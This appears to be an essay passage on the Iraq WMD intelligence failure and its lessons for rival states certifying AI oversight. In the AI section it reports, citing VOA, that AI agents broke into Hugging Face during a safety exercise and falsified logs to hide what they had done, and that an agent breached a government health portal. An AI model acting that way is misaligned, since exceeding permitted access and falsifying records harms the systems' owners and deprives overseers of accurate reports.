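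Officials can exaggerate a threat they sincerely fear, so proof that they oversold the evidence does not show that they were pretending to believe in the threat. The National Security Archive cites Donald Rumsfeld's talking points for a planning meeting in November 2001, which began "Focus on WMD", as a sign that he was looking for a justification. A defence secretary who was worried about the weapons might have written the same words. Similarly, Leffler and Butt draw opposite conclusions from the same letters between Blair and Bush.

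George Tenet, the CIA director, later wrote that he doubted weapons were the principal cause of the war. He was well placed to know, but his agency had taken much of the blame for the false estimate, and that estimate would matter less if the war had been fought for other reasons.

The school that says the administration feared weapons and terrorism above all struggles to explain why it chose Iraq over North Korea, which had a more advanced nuclear programme, or Iran, which did more to sponsor terrorism. The school that says it wanted dominance struggles to explain why the war did not come in 1998, when the inspectors left. Stieb suggests a middle position: Bush's advisers were so sure Saddam would not comply that their pessimism amounted to a decision to go to war. He also argues that they set the standard for successful inspections so high that failure was almost certain. The mistaken belief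 that Iraq had weapons still matters a great deal on this account, because it made a disarmed Iraq's answers look like defiance.

### How much of the bill belongs to the error

Even if the weapons claim was a pretext for war, it could work only if other people believed it. Congress authorized force in October 2002 by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Orton, who is sympathetic to the war, counts about twenty reasons in the resolution and says that only one depended on an active nuclear programme. But the resolution does not show which reasons won the votes. Jay Rockefeller, who became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told colleagues in that debate that Saddam would probably have nuclear weapons within five years, and John Kerry later complained of "trusting the intelligence we were selectively given", according to War and Decision's *Losing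 Ground on the Diplomatic Front*. Kerry was defending his own vote, so his complaint is weak evidence of how he would have voted with different intelligence.

The case is clearer for Britain. Blair's argument to Parliament on 18 March 2003 was about disarming Iraq. It is hard to imagine MPs approving the war, as they did by 412 votes to 149, if they had thought the weapons were gone. The United States could still have invaded without Britain.

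The share of the war's losses due to the error is the amount by which the error raised the chance of war. If, to use invented numbers, the United States had a 50% chance of invading without the false belief and was certain to invade with it, the error would account for half of the expected losses. Butt would put the share near zero, and Leffler would put it near 100%.

Decisions made after the invasion also caused some of the harm. Feith calls the occupation government, which lasted more than a year, the chief mistake of the war. American officials disbanded the Iraqi army in May 2003, and insurgents and militias carried out much of the killing that followed. The figures below are therefore an upper limit on the harm the misjudgment caused, not an estimate of it.

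### Counting the dead

Iraq Body Count, a British-based project, collects and cross-checks press reports of violent deaths and adds hospital, morgue and official figures. By March 2023, twenty years after the invasion, it had recorded about 187,000 to 210,000 civilians killed. Its total including combatants is around 300,000. These figures include deaths in the war against the Islamic State group from 2014 to 2017, which are harder to attribute to a mistake made in 2002.

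Household surveys instead estimate deaths from a random sample of homes. Interviewers ask who has died and when, and researchers compare the death rates before and after the invasion, then apply the difference to the whole population. *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham et al., 2006) found that the rate had risen from 5.5 to 13.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year. In a country of about 26 million, an extra 7.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year comes to roughly 650,000 over a little more than three years.

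*Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (2008), a much larger survey by Iraq's health ministry and the World Health Organization, produced a far lower figure for nearly the same period. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian and colleagues, 2013) covered the whole period of the American military presence.

| Survey | Households | Period after the invasion | Central estimate | 95 per cent range |
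|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham and colleagues | 1,849 | To July 2006 | 655,000 extra deaths, about 601,000 of them violent | 393,000 to 943,000 |
| Health ministry and WHO | 9,345 | To June 2006 | 151,000 violent deaths | 104,000 to 223,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | About 2,000 | To mid-2011 | 405,000 extra deaths | 48,000 to 751,000 |

The counts and the surveys differ partly because they use different definitions. Extra deaths include people who died because a hospital had closed or the water was dirty, and Iraq Body Count leaves those out. It also misses killings that nobody reported, which are most likely where reporters can't go, so its figure is close to a minimum.

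A few families can greatly change a survey's estimate. Burnham's interviewers recorded about 300 violent deaths after the invasion, so each one represented some 2,000 in the estimate. Critics argued that the team had chosen too many homes near main streets, where car bombs were common. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose details of his methods. His refusal made the estimate harder to check but did not prove it wrong. The health ministry's interviewers could not reach about a tenth of their areas because of the violence, so they filled the gap with Iraq Body Count's figures. Some families may also have been unwilling to tell government employees about a killing.

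The health ministry's survey is the better guide to violent deaths up to 2006 because its sample was five times larger. Hagopian's range is so wide that it shows little more than that the toll by 2011 was probably in the hundreds of thousands. All the surveys compare the war with the period just before it. Defenders of the invasion can reasonably reply that Saddam, who killed many people in 1988 and 1991, might have killed many more had he stayed in power, though no survey can measure that.

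Nearly 4,500 American service members died in Iraq between 2003 and 2011, along with 179 from Britain and about 140 from other coalition countries. About 32,000 Americans were wounded in action. These numbers are not in serious dispute, because armies record their own casualties.

### Displacement and money

By 2008 the UN's refugee agency estimated that more than four and a half million Iraqis were displaced, about two million of them abroad. Saddam's government had displaced roughly a million of these people before the invasion. *Creating Refugees* (Vine and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 9.2 million Iraqis have been displaced since 2003. That total includes people who fled the Islamic State and people who had since gone home, so it is not a count of those still displaced.

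Before the war, the White House budget office expected it to cost 50 to 60 billion dollars. The Congressional Research Service later counted 815 billion in war spending on Iraq up to 2014. Crawford (2023), in *Blood and Treasure*, put the cost at 1.79 trillion dollars by 2023, or 2.89 trillion with veterans' future care until 2050. Her total is higher because she adds interest on the borrowing, growth in the ordinary defence budget, and operations in Syria. The Congressional Research Service's figure is better for judging the 2003 decision, but it leaves out veterans' care, which is plainly a cost of the war. The Iraq Inquiry counted at least £9.2 billion in British spending.

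### Who believed the next warning

After searchers found no stockpiles, Bush stopped stressing the threat from Saddam and talked almost entirely about democracy. Feith argues in *How Bush Sold the War* that this further damaged the president. The change made it easier to believe that the weapons had never been the real reason for the war.

The strongest example of lost trust is the British vote on Syria. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The Joint Intelligence Committee told David Cameron, the prime minister, that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to be responsible. In the Commons debate on 29 August, Cameron conceded that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and MPs rejected his motion, which supported military action in principle, by 285 votes to 272.

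The margin was so narrow that Iraq could easily have been decisive, but so could several other things. Many MPs doubted that a few missile strikes would achieve anything or feared being drawn into a civil war. The motion also promised a second vote before any British attack, so some rebels were voting against an open-ended commitment. Labour's alternative required MPs to wait for the UN inspectors' report, and that requirement does look like a lesson from 2003. The inspectors confirmed in September that someone had used sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who.

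American warnings about Ukraine met similar doubts. On 3 February 2022 a State Department spokesman said that Russia planned to film a fake attack as an excuse for war. A reporter asked for the evidence and reminded him of the false claims about Iraq's weapons. On 17 February, a week before Russia invaded, Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged to the Security Council that some people distrusted American information because earlier intelligence had proved wrong.

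It is much less clear that Iraq explains why some allies were unconvinced. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm. They misjudged Putin's calculations, and could have done so without any memory of 2003. Washington also published far more detail, much earlier, than it had about Iraq, and anyone could see Russian troops massing in commercial satellite pictures.

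The inspectors' judgments proved more accurate than those of the intelligence agencies, at least on nuclear weapons. The IAEA and Mohamed ElBaradei shared the 2005 Nobel Peace Prize for their work in general, not for their findings in Iraq. The inspectors probably gained no more power to stop a war. The Bush administration also tried in 2005 to deny ElBaradei a third term as head of the IAEA, but gave up for lack of support, and the Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007.

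### Did other states learn not to disarm?

Many commentators say governments learned from Iraq that disarming does not protect them. North Korea has repeatedly made this argument. In April 2003 its foreign ministry said that "to allow disarming through inspection does not help avert a war", and in January 2016, after a nuclear test, its state news agency cited the fates of Saddam and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi.

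These statements are better evidence of how North Korea justifies its weapons than of why it built them. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. If it already wanted the bomb, it would have welcomed this justification.

The behaviour of other states in 2003 suggests the opposite. Libya approached British intelligence in March, just before the invasion, and agreed in December to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In November 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its work on nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003. Both governments may have feared that they would be invaded next. But they also had other reasons. Libya had been trying for years to escape sanctions, and inspectors had just exposed Iran's enrichment programme.

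Libya supports the argument that disarmament is dangerous better than Iraq does, because NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi in 2011, eight years after he had disarmed. Saddam is a weaker example of a leader punished for honesty, because he hid weapons for years and his final declaration still contained false statements. Iraq's case supports the narrower lesson that a true denial may not help a government that has destroyed its proof. Nobody has published records comparable to Saddam's tapes that show leaders in Pyongyang or Tehran drawing either lesson in private.

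### What accepting a false declaration could have cost

If the Security Council had accepted Iraq's account in the spring of 1995, it would have lifted the oil embargo on a government that was still hiding its biological weapons programme. Iraq would have kept the Al Hakam plant, which UNSCOM demolished in 1996, and would have had oil money to run it. Saddam had killed as many as 5,000 people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. He did not use the biological weapons he had ready in 1991 and might never have used anthrax, but the Council would have been relying on his restraint without knowing about the programme.

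War and Decision reports that Rumsfeld told a congressional committee in September 2002 that American agencies had repeatedly underestimated other countries' weapons, and had sometimes learned of a new capability ten years or more after a country had acquired it. He was right that this had happened, including in Iraq. But he cited only underestimates, so his testimony did not show how often the agencies had overestimated.

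Syria shows that the danger is real. After the 2013 sarin attack, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and gave them up for destruction. International inspectors kept warning that they could not regard its declaration as accurate and complete. In April 2017, another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and UN-backed investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

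Supporters of the Iraq war add that leaving Saddam in place under sanctions was becoming less safe each year. Feith argued in West Point Center for Oral History's *In the Whirlwind of a New Age* that Saddam was gradually breaking down the restrictions and had diverted billions of dollars from the UN programme that let him sell oil for food. Saddam had bought missile engines in breach of the embargo, but the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that he had used the money to rebuild his chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Inspectors were also back in Iraq, overseeing the destruction of the missiles, until the UN withdrew the inspectors just before the invasion.

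## The same risk when rival states judge AI certificates

A government that fears a rival's artificial intelligence can ask for a declaration, as the Security Council asked Iraq, but it must then decide whether to believe it. Under one possible arrangement, each state would certify its own oversight of AI instead of admitting foreign inspectors. It might certify that its companies test powerful models before release and that its armed forces never let a machine launch an attack on its own. This would appeal to military powers, because an inspector with enough access to judge an AI system may also be able to steal it.

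### From certified countries to self-certified ones

The idea adapts a proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, an August 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues. The paper suggested an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. The organisation would check whether each country's regulators met agreed standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise their airlines. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries specialised chips. If a state instead certified itself, including its military systems, there would be no outside judge, and the scheme would cover the systems the state most wants to keep secret.

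Later work has concentrated on checking whether states comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) asks how the American and Chinese governments could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement, and assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the history of arms control, citing the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a bad enough scare can make even rivals cooperate. That helps explain why states might sign an agreement, but Iraq's case is more useful for understanding what happens afterwards, when one state doubts another's declaration. These works do not make the comparison with Iraq, which is only an analogy.

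### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not got as far as certificates. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. On 25 September the White House announced further talks, to be held by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match except that the Americans called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit that week produced no formal AI agreement.

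Little has followed that anyone could check. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Ten days before that, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

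The most specific result concerns military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control.

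Bessent described the rule first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering "major military actions". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments still had to decide which operations were major and how much human involvement was enough. A certificate written on these terms could be true on one reading and false on the other, the same problem the "and" in Resolution 1441 caused. A commander who approved whatever the machine recommended would also satisfy the rule, and an outsider reading the log would see the same human approval as if the commander had weighed the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines in this way.

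### How a true certificate could look false

Suppose China certified that its armed forces did not use AI to break into foreign networks. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American analysts who compared the certificate with that belief would probably call it false, whoever was behind the attacks, just as the British did when they compared Iraq's declaration with their own dossier. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake with an American certificate of good oversight. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and that Australia later reported a breach of a government health portal by an OpenAI agent. Those incidents are evidence about American oversight, but they do not show that a certificate issued a year later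 is a lie. Analysts on either side could guard against this mistake by writing down, before they read a certificate, what they would expect to find if it were true.

In a dispute over AI certificates, unaccounted-for advanced chips would play the role that missing growth medium played in Iraq. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China, so no honest account includes the smuggled ones. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, a wider spread than in the estimates of Iraq's undeclared anthrax.

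An analyst who concludes from missing chips that a certificate is false must also assume that the chips still work, that someone has gathered them in one place with fast connections, and that they run forbidden work rather than something permitted, such as a bank's chatbot. Even if every chip a state owns is accounted for, the state could still be cheating by renting computing power abroad. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals on 16 November.

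A single informant could do as much damage as Curveball did. An engineer who had left a secret project at an AI company could describe real buildings and colleagues and make up the rest to get asylum, a job or revenge. Analysts in another country could confirm the buildings, but the rest would be hard to check because few people at the company see the whole project. Forged documents would also be harder to catch than the Niger letters, which the IAEA exposed by their careless mistakes. A forger with a current language model would make few of those.

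Deleted training records would pose the same problem as Iraq's undocumented destruction. Developers often delete logs and intermediate versions of their models to save storage or because the data contain private or copyrighted material, so a gap in the records is weak evidence of guilt. But suppose a laboratory discovers it has trained a model beyond an agreed limit, panics, and deletes the model and its logs. Its government then truthfully certifies that no such model exists. That government is in the position Iraq put itself in during July 1991, and it may not even know why its account is incomplete. Surviving records can also be false. According to VOA, the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, so a government could unknowingly hand over a falsified log.

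### Where AI differs from Iraq's weapons

UNSCOM could dig up 83 missile engines and take them off the list. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it without changing or removing the original. Inspectors who watched one copy being destroyed would not learn whether others remained, and no one could draw up a material balance.

A very large training run is easier to detect than a finished model. A chip like Nvidia's H100 draws about 700 watts, so 140,000 of them in one place would need almost 100 megawatts before cooling. That takes buildings, power lines and transformers that satellites can photograph. Finding such a run is like finding a uranium-enrichment plant, which the IAEA did well, whereas a finished model is as hard to find as a tanker of anthrax. Rivals should put more trust in certificates about training than in certificates about which models a state has kept.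 This advantage would shrink if developers learned to train dangerous models on fewer chips or spread the work over many small sites.

Iraq's nerve agent decayed, but an AI system can become more capable when users give it new tools or train it further. A government could honestly certify in March that no company in its territory has a model able to run a cyberattack unaided, and a company could have one by September. A rival that found the model then could easily conclude that the March certificate was false. Certificates would need to be dated and expire soon, and judges would need to ask what the state knew when it signed.

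The biggest difference is that a mistake might never be discovered. The world learned that Iraq's denial was mostly true because an invading army captured the archives and hundreds of Iraqis answered questions. Nobody is going to search China or the United States like that, so if a government falsely accused its rival, its analysts might go on using the method that had misled them.

### When most accusations are wrong

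Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 per cent of certificates are false, and that a check catches 90 per cent of the false ones but also flags 10 per cent of the true ones. Out of 1,000 certificates, 50 are false and the check catches 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 true ones. Of the 140 resulting accusations, 45, or about 32 per cent, are right. Most accusations are wrong, even though the check is right nine times out of ten, because true certificates far outnumber false ones.

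A second check with the same error rates changes this, provided its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table gives averages per 1,000 certificates.

| When a state accuses | False certificates caught, of 50 | True certificates accused, of 950 | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the certificate | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two independent checks both flag it | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
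| Either of two independent checks flags it | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |

Requiring both checks to agree removes nine out of ten false accusations, but it almost doubles the number of false certificates that get through, from 5 to 9.5.

The result also depends heavily on how common cheating is. If half of all certificates were false, 90 per cent of the accusations from a single check would be right. A flag will therefore not settle an argument between someone who thinks the rival cheats routinely and someone who thinks it rarely does. Skilled cheating makes matters worse for honest states. Suppose 5 per cent of certificates are false, but cheats spend enough to cut the check's success rate from 90 to 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 certificates, the check will catch 15 of the 50 false ones and still flag 95 true ones, so only about 14 per cent of accusations will be right.

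### The remedies, tried on Iraq

The obvious remedy is to keep records from the start. UNSCOM could trace Iraq's imported missiles because the foreign supplier had given UNSCOM their serial numbers. Chip makers could also supply serial numbers for new chips, but could not easily do so for chips that have already been smuggled. A laboratory could compute a short code from each day's training log and give the rival only the code. If the laboratory later had to show the log, the rival could recompute the code, and any alteration would produce a different one. This would prove that nobody had changed the log since the code was computed, but not that the log was accurate to begin with.

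The record-keeping remedy would have failed in Iraq in 1991, when the government was hiding the weapons and a record of their destruction would have revealed that they had existed. A state will record a violation only if admitting it is less damaging than hiding it. Resolution 1441 made admission more damaging, because any correction would have been evidence of a breach. An AI agreement would need to let states correct a certificate without penalty for a fixed period. Some states would abuse this by confessing only when they expected exposure, as Iraq did in 1995, but their rivals would still learn the truth.

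The Iraqi record better supports the use of a standing neutral inspector. The IAEA, which could draw on years of its own inspections, judged the declaration more accurately than anyone else. But self-certification appeals to states because it keeps inspectors out. A compromise might give a permanent body access to power meters and chip inventories at large data centres but not to the models themselves, although this would leave most military uses unexamined. An inspector also cannot make states accept its findings. On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began within two weeks.

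Agreeing early on steps for clarification would also have helped. UNMOVIC often could not list what would settle an open question, and Amir al-Saadi made his proposals only when an army was gathering. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer another's request for clarification, and an AI agreement could copy that deadline. It should also specify what evidence would be enough and what happens when honest people cannot produce it.

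*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that China and the United States first agree on a definition of "major risk". They would then settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what follows if they don't. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system that required its own companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a government could not honestly certify much about its companies.

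The last remedy is to use several independent checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers, though much of the technology does not exist yet. In theory this is the most powerful remedy, as the table shows, but only if the checks really are independent. American analysts thought they had several sources on Iraq's mobile factories, but nearly all the reports came from Curveball. If a whistleblower's tip tells satellite analysts which building to watch, and they then interpret every lorry there in the light of the tip, their analysis is no longer a fully separate check.

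### Why some would rather accuse wrongly

Many people who worry about AI would object that this caution protects the wrong party. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA. If a rival might secretly build one, accepting a false certificate could be far worse than leaving Iraq with some old anthrax, and no one could undo it. Under the rule that weighs the two mistakes against each other, someone who thinks a false clearance is nine times worse than a false accusation should accuse whenever the chance of being right is above 10 per cent, so a 32 per cent chance is easily enough.

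The arithmetic is correct, but a false accusation is also more dangerous now, because China has nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq could not strike back at the United States. A state also has less reason to stay honest if it expects its rival to call it a liar anyway. Saddam stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998 after he decided that sanctions would continue whatever he did, although he did not rebuild his chemical or biological weapons.

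How much suspicion justifies an accusation depends on what the accusation would lead to. A 10 per cent suspicion is enough if the result is a request for records and a second check, and fear of a false clearance is a good reason to make the accusation. Even 32 per cent is weak grounds for one that leads to sanctions, sabotage or an unrestrained race. Requesting records and checking again takes time, however. The IAEA wanted two or three more months in 2003, and a government that expected a rival's system to do irreversible harm within weeks would not feel able to wait that long.
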